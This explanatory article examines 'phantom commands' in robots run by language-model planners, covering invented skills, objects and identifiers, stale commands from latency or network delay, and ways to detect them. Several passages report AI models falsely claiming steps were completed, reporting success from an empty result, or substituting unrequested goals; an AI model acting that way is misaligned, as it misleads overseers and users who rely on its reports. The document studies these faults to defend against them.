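# Phantom commands in layered robots: how stale or invented outputs of a reasoning layer reach the controller, and how to check them

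## Layered robot control and what counts as a phantom command

A robot that takes requests in ordinary language usually runs two layers of software at once. The reasoning layer is usually a large language model (LLM) or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. It turns a request such as "tidy the kitchen" into goals or steps, which takes from a tenth of a second to several seconds. The faster control layer turns each goal into motor commands, up to a thousand times a second. A phantom command is an instruction that reaches the control layer although nothing in the present situation supports it, either because the model made something up or because the facts behind the instruction have since changed.

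### Why robots have layers

Robot control is divided into layers because some decisions have to be made much faster than others. A walking robot that starts to tip has a fraction of a second to move a foot, so its balance loop has to run every few milliseconds. Working out how to clear a table takes far longer, whether the planner is a search algorithm or a language model. If one loop did both jobs, the robot would fall over before the plan was ready.

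Until about 1985, according to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most roboticists had a robot sense, build a model of the world, plan, and then carry out the plan, with information flowing in only one direction. The world could change during planning and invalidate the plan before it started. When one step turned out differently than expected, the robot still executed the later steps, in the wrong circumstances. Gat reports that the result was called "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and hit its emergency stop.

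Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986 instead wired simple behaviours from sensors to motors, with no plan and very little stored information that could become outdated. Such robots moved quickly and avoided obstacles well, but did not progress much beyond that. One of the most capable, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office, but according to Gat there is no record of it ever completing a retrieval without a fault.

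Around 1991, at least three groups independently arrived at nearly the same compromise, the three-layer architecture. At the bottom, a controller runs feedback loops that tie sensors closely to motors, for tasks such as following a wall or moving to a point without hitting anything. Each pass through the loop must take a short and bounded time. Above it, a sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller should run and supplies the parameters. The sequencer may store a record of past events, but it does not search ahead. The planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, runs slow computations in a separate process, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before the planner returns an answer. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. On Gat's robot Alfred, which searched a maze for a coffeepot at a contest in 1993, the controller ran on a small onboard computer,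 and a serial cable connected it to a laptop mounted on top that ran the other two layers.

One of Gat's rules is that anything the controller stores, except to filter sensor readings, should expire after a fixed time, so that if it stops matching the world, the error lasts no longer than that. This rule bears directly on phantom commands because a command from a slower layer is much the same sort of stored information.

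### A language model on top

Current designs keep this arrangement but change the upper layers. *TypeGo* (Chen, Schott and Zhong, 2026) describes a runtime for the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, in which language models serve as Gat's deliberator and sequencer. One model splits a task into subtasks and reviews the split every two seconds. Another turns the current subtask into calls to ready-made routines and queues up to three steps. A reflex layer, written in plain Python without a model, checks 100 times a second for conditions such as an obstacle closer than 0.2 m. Between plan reviews, the reflex layer runs 200 times, and a robot walking at 0.5 m/s travels one metre.

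The queue is meant to hide planning delays. In the same tests, with GPT-5.4 as the model, a planner that chose one action at a time paused for 1.25 seconds on average between actions, and a planner that wrote the entire plan in advance took 3.27 seconds to make its first move. TypeGo cut the time to the first move to 0.87 seconds by sending one quick action while the slower models were still running, but that action matched the eventual plan only about 60% of the time.

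In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) tried six language models as the upper layer of a ship-maintenance robot, calling the model twice a second with a new frame of perception data each time. The lower layer was a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, which kept running however long the model took. Humanoids need higher rates. When the robot maker Figure introduced *Helix*, it said that vision-language models are general but slow, while policies that map camera images to movement are fast but narrow. In that first version, the reasoning part ran at about 7 to 9 Hz and the motor policy at 200 Hz, according to VIPS's specification page, *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. The successor adds a third network underneath. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives rates of 200 Hz for joint targets and 1 kHz for balance and actuator commands, but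 no rate for the reasoning layer.

The type of planner in the top layer also affects which errors are possible. A classical planner builds plans from the actions and places in its world model. That model may be out of date, but the planner cannot name a room that was never added to it. A language model generates free text, so it can output any room name, including one that doesn't exist. Zhang and Lu (2023), in *Bridging Intelligence and Instinct*, cited this unpredictability as their reason for a lower layer that checks every incoming command and may refuse it.

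### From a spoken request to motor current

When a person tells a wheeled robot with one arm to "bring me the red cube", speech recognition turns the sound into text. The reasoning layer receives this text, a picture or description of the scene and, usually, a list of the robot's skills, which are tested routines with named arguments, such as navigate_to(place). It then outputs a plan, such as navigate_to(table), pick(red_cube), navigate_to(user), hand_over(). *OpenGo* (2026) presents software for a robotic dog in which the plan is also an ordered list of skills with their parameters, and the model can choose only from a library of validated skills.

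Ordinary code then splits the plan into calls and hands them over one at a time; each hand-over is called a dispatch. On the ship-maintenance robot, a request for a new thermostat becomes the call SEARCH(stores-zone, thermostat). A translation layer unpacks the call into flags and parameters in shared memory, where the lower layer reads them. Some systems start acting before the plan is finished. *GhostShell* (2025) describes a four-legged prototype that processes the model's output from the first token (a word or piece of a word) and acts while the model is still writing.

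Below the skill call, commands no longer contain words. The navigation skill looks up the table's coordinates, computes a path and sends the wheels a stream of velocity commands. The pick skill computes a trajectory, which is a list of joint angles with a time for each. A joint controller compares each target angle with the measured one and sets the torque that will reduce the difference. At the last boundary, the command becomes electrical as the motor drive switches the supply on and off in pulses. The pulse width sets the average current, which sets the torque. Nobody could tell from a current of two amperes in the shoulder motor that the arm was reaching for a cube, or whether the cube exists.

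Much of this traffic travels over ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a messaging system that lets separate programs on one or more computers exchange data. Labellerr's *How ROSClaw Connects Large Language Models to Robots*, a vendor's guide, outlines its three main channels. A topic is a named stream that some programs publish and others read; /cmd_vel carries velocity commands and /scan carries laser scanner readings. A service is a request with a single reply. An action is a long-running job with progress reports, such as a drive to a waypoint. In the example, navigate_to would typically start an action, and the program behind that action would cause velocity commands to appear on /cmd_vel.

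*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned components, places ROS 2 topics at the boundary between the decision software and the system beneath it. It places device drivers, the CAN bus (a wiring standard also used in cars) and pulse-width signals between that system and the hardware. Running the model in the cloud adds a network link. Chen and colleagues' Go2 robot relied on a laptop, a separate graphics server and a cloud service, with Wi-Fi between the machines.

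In Figure's robots, the reasoning layer passes down a latent instead of a skill call such as navigate_to(table). A latent is a set of numbers that the next network has learned to interpret. A programmer can check "table" against a list of known places, but there is no such list for a latent.

### Two kinds of phantom command

A fabricated command names a skill, object, value or goal that the model made up. For example, if someone asks for a parcel from the storeroom in a building that has no storeroom, the model may invent map coordinates for one. The robot drives there because the coordinates are well formed. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar case from simulation, in which the model received a corrupted coordinate, flagged as such. Where no code enforced a refusal, the model tried to reconstruct an approximate position from the surrounding text and sent the rover out.

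A stale command fit the situation it was computed from but no longer fits when the robot executes it. For example, the reasoning layer sends the robot through a doorway, somebody parks a trolley there, and the robot still sets off for the doorway. The delay between computing a command and executing it can be very short. In a case Oruganti and colleagues describe, the model steers by waypoints and must itself issue a STOP as soon as the part it is looking for comes into view, but the robot has driven past by the time the STOP arrives.

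Asking whether a command would ever have been right usually helps to tell stale commands from invented ones, but some cases are awkward. The developer of *ros2_lingua*, an add-on for ROS 2, points out that a model typically gets its list of available actions as fixed text, which goes out of date as soon as one of the programs on the robot stops running. If the model then calls a missing action that is still on its list, the command looks invented but is stale.

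Nobody can recognise a phantom command from its wording alone, because whether a command is supported also depends on the robot's surroundings. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, give the example of "move forward", which may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, go further and conclude that a single check before execution cannot be enough, since a small change in the physical state can make a safe action hazardous. That conclusion seems right for long movements, but it is probably too strict for a command that takes half a second in an empty room.

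The definition requires a command to reach the control layer. If the model makes up a skill name and the software rejects it, the model has erred but no phantom command has occurred. A pointless drive to an empty corner counts even if it causes no harm.

"Phantom command" is not a standard term, and the names in use cover different parts of the ground:

- "Hallucinated action" covers invention only.
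- "False dispatch", the measure in *Physical Agentic AI*, counts commands that the system should have refused, whatever was wrong with them.
- "Stale-plan execution" and the "temporal validity failure" of Oruganti and colleagues refer to timing.
- "Ghost command" comes from a post on the ROS developers' forum, *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, and means an old /cmd_vel message that a bad wireless link delivers late.

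Some papers also use similar terms for things other than phantom commands. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), a phantom success is credit that a benchmark gives a robot for a task it has not done as instructed, and the "ghost" in *GhostShell* is the language model.

Stale commands are as old as robot planning, and the robot that the researcher ran after was acting on one. Fabricated commands, at least of the current kind, appeared with language models.

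### Failures of other kinds

Suppose a user tells a robot to ram a person, and it does. The person is there, the skill exists, and the command fits both the request and the scene, so a check against the facts would pass it. The robot has faithfully obeyed a harmful request, and the defence has to be a rule about what the robot may do. Huang and colleagues survey the jailbreaks users employ to make models accept such requests. They add that jailbreaks developed for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans call functions that do not exist. In these cases, the invented call protects people from the harmful plan if it is caught in time.

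Commands forged by an intruder are harder to distinguish from phantom commands. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots with language models, has one entry for software that passes on a model's plan without validating its speeds, waypoints or other parameters. A separate entry covers an attacker on the wireless link who alters commands in transit or records valid ones and replays them later. The robot may be unable to tell a replayed command from a stale one, although only the replayed one is sent with intent to attack. Security traditionally deals with deliberate attacks and safety with faults, but Feng and colleagues note that in robots the consequences of the two often converge. The remedies still differ because an attacker can forge a timestamp as well as a command, so the robot needs proof of who sent the message.

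The last kind of fault that resembles a phantom command is a correct command badly executed, as when the cube is on the table and the robot reaches for it, but the gripper slips. Ma and colleagues stress that a command can match the user's intent and still violate the limits of geometry, dynamics or contact. An investigator needs separate records of what the model proposed, what the software issued and what the robot did to tell such cases from phantom commands. The test system in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) keeps all three. The developer who wrote about ghost commands reports in a later post in the same thread, *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, that he has turned his guard for late messages into a passive monitor for wheel slip and jumps in the robot's position estimate. These faults occur when the commands arrive safely but the robot fails to carry them out.

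## How a reasoning layer invents a command

A fabricated command usually begins with a request that the robot cannot carry out. For example, the cup is not in the room, the robot has no skill for the job, or the user has not specified which box to move. The language model should then return no command, and perhaps ask the user a question. Models often return a plausible command instead, because of their training, the instructions in the prompt, and the limited information they have about the robot.

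### Why the output is rarely "none"

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The finished model produces likely continuations, which may not be true of the room the robot is in. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) removed the soap and the washing machine from the list of objects in a simulated home, then gave models a task that needed them. The models tended to put the washing machine back into the plan, but not the soap. *HEAL* attributes this to co-occurrence, meaning that some words appear together so often in the training text that a model given one tends to produce the other.

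Missing things are also hard to notice in text. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which includes a set of unsolvable tasks, found that models handled openly conflicting constraints far better than missing information. Conflicting constraints appear in the prompt, but nothing there shows that a cup the task needs is missing.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to correct this. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that most tests of agents (language models that call software tools) contain only solvable tasks and reward persistence. They built 1,036 unsolvable tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used, and instructed each model to judge first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, still carried on in 23.5% of cases, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9%. These were software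 tasks, so the figures show a general tendency and do not predict how a robot would behave.

The prompt often makes invented commands more likely. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a typical planner prompt. It listed the robot's abilities, asked what the robot would do to complete the task and called for a concise, action-oriented answer, but it never mentioned declining. On 1,000 requests that the robot should have declined or questioned, GPT-5.4 Mini did so 15.4% of the time. With an added policy that made abstaining a valid answer, the rate rose to 88.3%. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model for robot planning, it rose from 18.2% to 90.8%.

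Much of the planners' apparent inability to abstain therefore comes from the prompt, which is easy to change. However, every request in that experiment called for abstention, so it did not test whether the planners had also begun to refuse valid requests. That is a risk, because just adding "not found" to the possible outputs can make a robot give up too early, as *VLN-NF* (2026) found in a test where simulated robots look for objects that may not exist.

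Finally, the model has no direct access to the robot's software, so its only information about the robot is what the prompt contains, such as a skill list, a scene description or a camera image. Without a skill list, it writes names that sound like robot functions. In *Physical Agentic AI*, adding the list raised the share of planned steps that matched real skills from 51% to 96% for a simulated drone and rover, and from 9% to 91% for a humanoid and a four-legged robot.

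### Names and numbers that match nothing

The easiest fabrication to catch is a call to a skill that does not exist. When no skill on the robot covers a request, the reasoning layer may output a well-formed call to a function nobody wrote. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives examples from ordinary software. After many examples of delete_file, a model may output wipe_disk, or it may call transfer_funds with its real amount argument and an invented override flag. Checking each function and argument against the list of real ones will catch both errors.

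A plan can also rely on an invented ability even when the robot can perform every action in it. When a request needed a sense that the robot lacked, GPT-5.4 often proposed a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting the object. Yeke and colleagues counted 188 such plans, although their robot had only a camera and a gripper. A lookup would accept the grasp and the lift because the robot can do both, but the robot can't take the measurement that the plan needs from them.

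The next form is a command about an object or place that does not exist. One request in *HEAL* was to put the books into a carton, in a scene that contained a floor, a shelf and a carton but no books. The model produced a goal in which book.n.01_1 and book.n.01_2 were inside the carton. It had invented two books, apparently because the request used the plural, and had numbered them in the simulator's format. A person reading the plan might well miss this, but code that compares the names with the scene list would catch it if the list is complete.

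This comparison is impossible when the model outputs movements instead of names. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion. When the testers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood, and the error became visible only when the gripper closed without grasping anything.

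A made-up number in place of a missing one is harder to spot than a made-up name. In *Physical Agentic AI*, for example, the model replaced a corrupted coordinate with a guess. The rover's permitted area ran from −6 to 10 m on both axes, so a range check would have passed any invented point inside that square. The software can catch this error only by checking where the number came from.

A reasoning layer can also make up an identifier it lacks. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant, built on the model Qwen3-32B, that searched for defects at a bonding station using the identifier BOND-1, which did not exist. The database returned no rows, and the model treated this as an absence of failures and reported that quality at the station was excellent. The mistake went unnoticed because the software returned an empty result instead of an error. Checking the identifier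 against a list of valid stations would have exposed it. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls whose parameters accepted any text, the model made up 43% of the identifiers.

### Commands in which every name is real

Sometimes the model supplies a goal that the user never stated. For example, a user may say "Move that over there" without pointing at anything and with no earlier conversation. If the planner returns a command to move the cup to the shelf, both objects may exist, but the user mentioned neither. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's most common type of error, with 964 plans, was choosing one plausible target without asking. The model went ahead in all 420 cases where several objects fitted the description. Some of these choices are harmless, since a person who asks for the red bowl when there are two may be happy with either, but others could send the wrong patient's medicine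 across a ward.

The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that commercial robots made motions nobody had requested.

Checking a command against the robot's skills or the scene cannot reveal that the user never stated its goal, because the command is consistent with both. Comparing the command with the request helps only if the request is specific enough. The usual remedy is to ask the user, which takes time and becomes tiresome if the robot asks about every object.

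With an impossible destination, the model may put a real but unrequested one in its place. *Physical Agentic AI* tested the request "carry the red cube to the rooftop helipad" on a crew that had no such location. The output depended on how much the planner, GPT-5.4 mini, knew about the robots:

| What the prompt contained | What the planner returned | What a lookup finds |
|---|---|---|
| No skill list | A skill that does not exist | Unknown skill |
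| A list of skills | place_on_table("rooftop_helipad") | Unknown place |
| Skills, places and workflow rules | navigate_to_location("dropoff") | Nothing wrong |

The paper calls this change "retrieval-induced substitution", because retrieving more information for the prompt replaced an obvious invention with a plausible wrong action. The drop-off point exists and the robot can reach it, so if the robot went there, the navigation skill would report success and the log would show a completed trip. To detect the error, the software must keep the original request and compare the destination with it. A simple lookup isn't enough for this comparison, because a planner has to translate the user's words into the robot's place names, and "the kitchen" may correctly become a waypoint with another name.

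This evidence is thin because it comes from one request to one model, tested with stand-ins for the robot interfaces, so no robot drove to the wrong place. The paper leaves open how substitution varies between models, but *HEAL* contains similar cases from other models. One model, asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, turned on the shower. Another, asked to pick up and stroke a cat, wrote that there was no cat and then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers.

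Both examples came from the Claude and Gemini families, which invented the fewest objects in the same study. The study's measure counts only objects that are absent from the scene, so turning on the shower does not raise the score. A low hallucination rate may therefore partly reflect substitutions that the measure cannot count, which are hardly better for the user.

### Steps reported as done

In the last form, the model reports a step as done although the step never ran. The false report moves no motor itself, but it leads to a wrong command next. If a humanoid is supposed to load a cube onto a four-legged robot, and the model wrongly records the loading as complete, it will send the four-legged robot off empty. The command to leave names a real skill and the right place, and it comes in the right order, but it assumes a loading step that never happened.

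In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) found false claims of success in a simulated robot with an arm on a wheeled base. The robot's tasks were to put objects in a cupboard and to swap two objects. The language model had to keep track of how the world had changed, with no separate database of facts. At the end of each task, the model wrote a report on whether it had succeeded, and the software saved the report for later tasks. A false claim of success could therefore also cause errors in a plan made days later.

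A larger test shows how unreliable such reports can be. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated homes. The models saw only camera images and received no signal that an action had worked. They had to finish with a report, which the testers compared with the simulator's hidden state. In the simplest tasks, models only had to say whether a visible object was, for example, open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a correct report in 90.4% of these episodes and GPT-5.4 in 72.0%. Across all tasks, false reports made up a large share of the failures of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while some other models more often ran out of steps without reporting.

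Withholding all feedback makes the test harder than work on most real robots, where a skill normally returns a status. But software agents make false claims even when they can check the true state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signal completion did so in 75.8% of their failed tasks on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Some had only read an app's state and changed nothing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that model developers now track the problem, and that Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. A robot whose planner relies on other models for progress reports would have the same weakness.

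A false report is easier to detect when something independent of the model records the step, such as a skill's return value, a gripper sensor or a fresh camera image. A person who reads only the model's summary has nothing to compare it with.

### How often planners invent things

*HEAL* measured invented objects directly. It took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and altered either the request or the scene so that the two no longer matched. It ran the resulting 2,574 prompts on 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash and several Llama models. Each model received the request and a text description of the scene, and had to return formal goals such as "book inside carton". The main measure was the share of objects mentioned in the output that were not in the scene.

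With the original prompts in VirtualHome, that share was 1.0% for GPT-4o. Replacing the scene with an unrelated one, so that every object needed for the task was missing, raised it to 36.8%. The same change raised it from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.1% to 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from zero to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In BEHAVIOR, whose requests are more literal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented nothing after this change, but GPT-4o reached 31.9%. The paper suggests that vague VirtualHome tasks, such as writing an email, force the model to fill in steps and the objects they require.

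Some counted errors are less serious than others. Another variant replaced object names with synonyms, and a model was counted as hallucinating if it wrote "bucket" when the scene list had "pail". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst on this variant in VirtualHome, at 31.0%. A robot that looked up "bucket" would probably refuse a task it could have done, which is a nuisance but not a phantom command.

Telling three smaller models which objects they had invented and asking for a corrected answer helped only partly. With the unrelated scene, the share of objects in Gemma-2-9b's VirtualHome plans that were missing from the scene fell from 52.6% to 38.2%.

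The models in *HEAL* are now old, but Yeke and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026. They used 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets and 6,069 requests that called for a refusal or a question. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model declined or asked a question, under the planner prompt that did not mention declining.

| Model | All requests | Object not in the scene | Several objects fit | Object or place left unclear |
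|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0 | 75.2 | 6.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 59.4 | 2.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8 | 47.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2 | 23.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Newer models clearly have this problem too, as does the one built for robots. Within the GPT-5.4 family, size made little difference. But a model that fails to decline a request has not always invented a target. GPT-5.4 went ahead with about 5,300 requests, and the paper's analysis, which used GPT-5.4 Mini to sort the answers, found an invented target in 430 of them, or about 8%. In another 702, the model treated an uncertain target as if the image had confirmed it. A further 287 plans assumed that a search would find the object. That is a reasonable start if the robot can look in the next room,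 but less reasonable if it never considers that the search might fail.

Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.6 could also have led to wrong labels, because it produced the scene descriptions from which the requests were derived. More importantly, no robot moved in either study. Chakraborty and colleagues scored formal goals and Yeke and colleagues scored written plans, so the figures measure what models propose. How many of those proposals become phantom commands depends on the software that receives them.

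It is also unclear whether more reasoning before the answer helps. In *HEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of invention for the unrelated scene in VirtualHome was 36.0% with thinking mode on and 18.4% with it off. Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of requests with no reasoning, 14.8% with a little and about 12% at the medium setting. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which tests models on questions that require a tool they do not have, also concludes that stronger reasoning makes models invent tools more. But Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning consistently helped software agents recognise impossible tasks.

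The instructions may account for the difference. Cheng and colleagues told their agents to decide first whether the task was possible, whereas the robot planners had to say how they would complete it. A planner asked how to complete a task could easily spend extra reasoning on finding a workaround. This is a guess, because neither team varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning together, but it would be fairly easy to test.

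## How a sound command becomes out of date

A stale command was right when the reasoning layer computed it, but since then a person has moved, the user has changed the request, or the robot has driven on. A command can become stale in five ways. The model may take too long to answer, a network may delay messages and then deliver them all at once, or a reply may arrive after the user has cancelled the goal. A component may follow an old plan even though it already has the new facts. A robot may also carry out one series of planned movements while the model is still computing the next.

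### Command age

Command age is the time from the observation behind a command to the moment the robot executes the command. It includes the time it takes for the camera to deliver an image, the network to carry it to the model, the model to compute an answer, and the answer to travel back, plus any wait behind other commands. Software that starts timing only when the model sends the answer misses most of these delays. If the model spent three seconds computing a command and sent it 10 ms ago, the software measures an age of 10 ms, but the robot is about to act on an image more than three seconds old.

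Published delay figures cover different intervals. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) measures from when an observation arrives to when the resulting actions are ready for the controller, which includes network time but not camera delay. In *VLALagBench*, a set of tests with moving objects, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure from when the image is captured to when the action is executed, which is command age as defined here.

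To measure age this way, the command has to carry the time of its observation. A reply in the thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi* describes a method for robots that a person steers remotely. The robot stamps each video frame with its own time, and the operator's device sends back the latest frame's stamp with each command. The robot then compares the stamp with its clock and ignores the command if the difference exceeds a limit, say 500 ms. Both times come from the robot's clock because the clocks of two devices may disagree. The same method should work when the operator is a language model.

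A command also keeps ageing while it is in force. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the model's output as based on data one model delay old and applied until the next successful call. If every call takes 3 s and the next begins at once, a setting is 3 s old when it arrives and 6 s old when the next one replaces it. If one call times out after 3 s, the old setting stays in force until it is 9 s old.

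### How long models take

In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) timed how long GPT-4o took to interpret typed requests for a small drone and for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. The model took 2.4 to 5.6 s for requests to turn or move, and from 1.7 s to more than 10 s for other requests. The slowest were questions that called for a long answer.

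Delays are no shorter in more recent measurements. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, found median delays of 3.7 to 5.9 s per command for three cloud models. In one of the two test conditions, GPT-4o mini took 13 s or longer for one command in twenty. A small model on a local graphics card had a median of 1.26 s. The delay can also grow during a session because the model has to process a longer and longer conversation. In one run with Claude, without the provider's cache for repeated text, it rose from 17.6 s in early turns to 85.0 s in late ones.

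In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) had nine vision-language models choose among possible paths for a delivery-type robot on pavements. Median delays ranged from 1.7 s for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 22.0 s for GPT-5 Nano, so small models are not always fast. Running the model on the robot removes the network delay but may make the total delay longer. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) notes that a reasoning model on an onboard computer can run for most of a minute.

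Sometimes the delay comes mainly from the software around the model. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system that lets people adjust a robot's skills by speech, touch or drawing. The system initially took 15.4 s on average to apply a change. Its developers then rewrote the surrounding software in C++, which cut the time for spoken-language changes to 2 to 3 s, including the model's processing time. Switching to a faster model instead would have saved little time.

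### How far the world moves in the meantime

Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, so the gap closes at 2.4 m/s. If the robot's command is based on a camera image taken 2.9 s ago, the gap has since shrunk by 2.9 × 2.4 ≈ 7.0 m. A person who was 8 m away in the image is now 1 m away. The table shows the same calculation for a newer command and for two easier situations.

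| Situation | Closing speed | Command 0.3 s old | Command 2.9 s old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and person approach each other | 2.4 m/s | 0.72 m | 7.0 m |
| Person approaches a robot that is standing still | 1.4 m/s | 0.42 m | 4.1 m |
| Robot approaches a shelf | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 2.9 m |

The shelf is a special case because it has not moved since the image was taken. A command to drive to a point on the map in front of the shelf therefore stays correct however old it is, but a command to drive three metres forward goes out of date because the robot has already covered most of that distance.

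Even if the robot stops while the model computes a command, people and objects around it can keep moving. In Iqbal's tests, the robot never collided while it was moving, but in 23% of offline missions and 32% of live ones, simulated pedestrians who never gave way walked into it after it had stopped. This is a harsh test, since most people walk round a stationary robot.

Whether an error matters also depends on how precise the task is. *Alpha* (2026) tested a robot arm picking up a block using position data that was 0.5 s old. The block had sunk 2.5 cm in that time while settling on the table, but the open gripper tolerated an error of about 3.5 cm, and both planners succeeded in 15 out of 15 trials. Wen and colleagues used objects that moved only 1 cm in 100 ms (0.1 m/s), but a model delay of that length cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Part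 of that loss came from pauses in the robot's movement, not from old images.

Delay can also make the choice of skill wrong. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing* (2026) counts "stale commitments", in which a planner chooses to grasp a moving object, but the object is out of reach by the time the skill starts. The count includes only cases where another skill, such as waiting for the object, would still have worked after the same delay. Every main planner in the comparison succeeded less often as the delay grew.

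Many benchmarks cannot show commands going out of date. Wen and colleagues point out that if nothing in the scene moves, a slow model only finishes later. Some tests even pause the simulated world while the model computes. *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models* ran identical episodes with and without this pause and found that pausing overstated success.

### Late messages and cancelled goals

A network can add delay unevenly. Suppose a program sends 20 velocity commands a second over Wi-Fi and the link fails for two seconds. If the messaging system is set to deliver every message, it may store the 40 old commands and send them to the robot all at once when the link recovers. The developer who started the ghost-command thread warns that such bursts can require abnormal acceleration. A heartbeat, which only checks that messages are still arriving, would not detect that they are old. A setting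 that makes messages expire would help, provided that it measures their age from the time of the observation.

Replies can also arrive out of order, so that older advice replaces newer advice. Peng and colleagues' robot sends a new picture to the model every second without waiting for the previous answer, so several requests are pending at once. Over a mobile network, the answers often came back in the wrong order, so the robot's software uses the answer with the newest timestamp rather than the last to arrive.

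Checking a command's age does not detect a reply to a cancelled goal. For example, a user sends a robot to fetch a cup, then calls out "stop, come back" while the model is still working on the next step. Half a second later, the model's reply arrives with a command to enter the kitchen. The image behind it is recent, the kitchen exists and the way is clear, but the user no longer wants the cup. To detect this, the software has to record which goal each request served and discard the reply if that goal has ended.

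TypeGo, the runtime for a four-legged robot, keeps a separate record for each task. A new instruction from the user normally ends the old task, whereas a brief reaction, such as turning to a person who walks into view, only pauses it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model took about 1.2 s to rebuild its queue of upcoming steps when a task resumed after an interruption. This rebuilding is worthwhile, although they list it as overhead, because the model chose the old steps before the interruption and those steps may be out of date.

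### Old plans and new facts

Sometimes a robot keeps following an old plan even though it has already received newer information. Chen and colleagues told their robot to go to a hallway when the path was blocked. One planner wrote the whole plan in advance and followed it without feedback. It stalled in all ten trials, although the robot's software was receiving camera images and laser scans throughout. A planner that chose one step at a time detected and reported the failure in seven of ten trials, and TypeGo did so in eight.

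A faster model would not have helped the planner that stalled, since it made no new observations after writing the plan. Gat described the same fault in the robots built before 1985. But constantly revising the plan can also cause failures. When the task was to find a chair in the hallway and photograph it, the planner with the fixed plan succeeded nine times out of ten and the other two planners only six, because chairs already in view distracted them.

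### Actions planned in chunks

Vision-language-action models usually produce a chunk, or series of future actions, in a single call. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the model π0.5 produces 50 actions of 20 ms each, or one second of movement. The robot usually executes part of the chunk, here 25 actions, and then requests a new one. No new image affects what the robot does during those 25 actions, which *SmolVLA* (2025) calls running open-loop. With a model delay of 76 ms and another 10 to 20 ms for the local network, the last of the 25 actions is based on an image almost 0.6 s old.

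In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of each chunk of actions, then stops and waits for the next chunk. In asynchronous execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause. But by the time the new chunk is ready, the time for its first few actions has passed. *VLASH* (2025) explains that if the robot starts with those actions, it applies movements meant for one interval to a later one, when the scene and the robot's position have changed. The remedy is to skip the outdated actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a model that takes 80 ms to compute a chunk on a high-end consumer graphics card, starts each new chunk at the action that matches the elapsed time.

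Asynchronous execution does not by itself make commands fresher. If the model takes L control steps to compute a chunk and the robot executes H actions from it, the first action is L steps old when executed and the last is L + H − 1 steps old. Wen and colleagues therefore put the average age at (H − 1)/2 + L. This holds whether the robot waits for each chunk or starts the next call just in time. With 50 ms steps, a two-step delay and five actions per chunk, the average age is four steps, or 200 ms.

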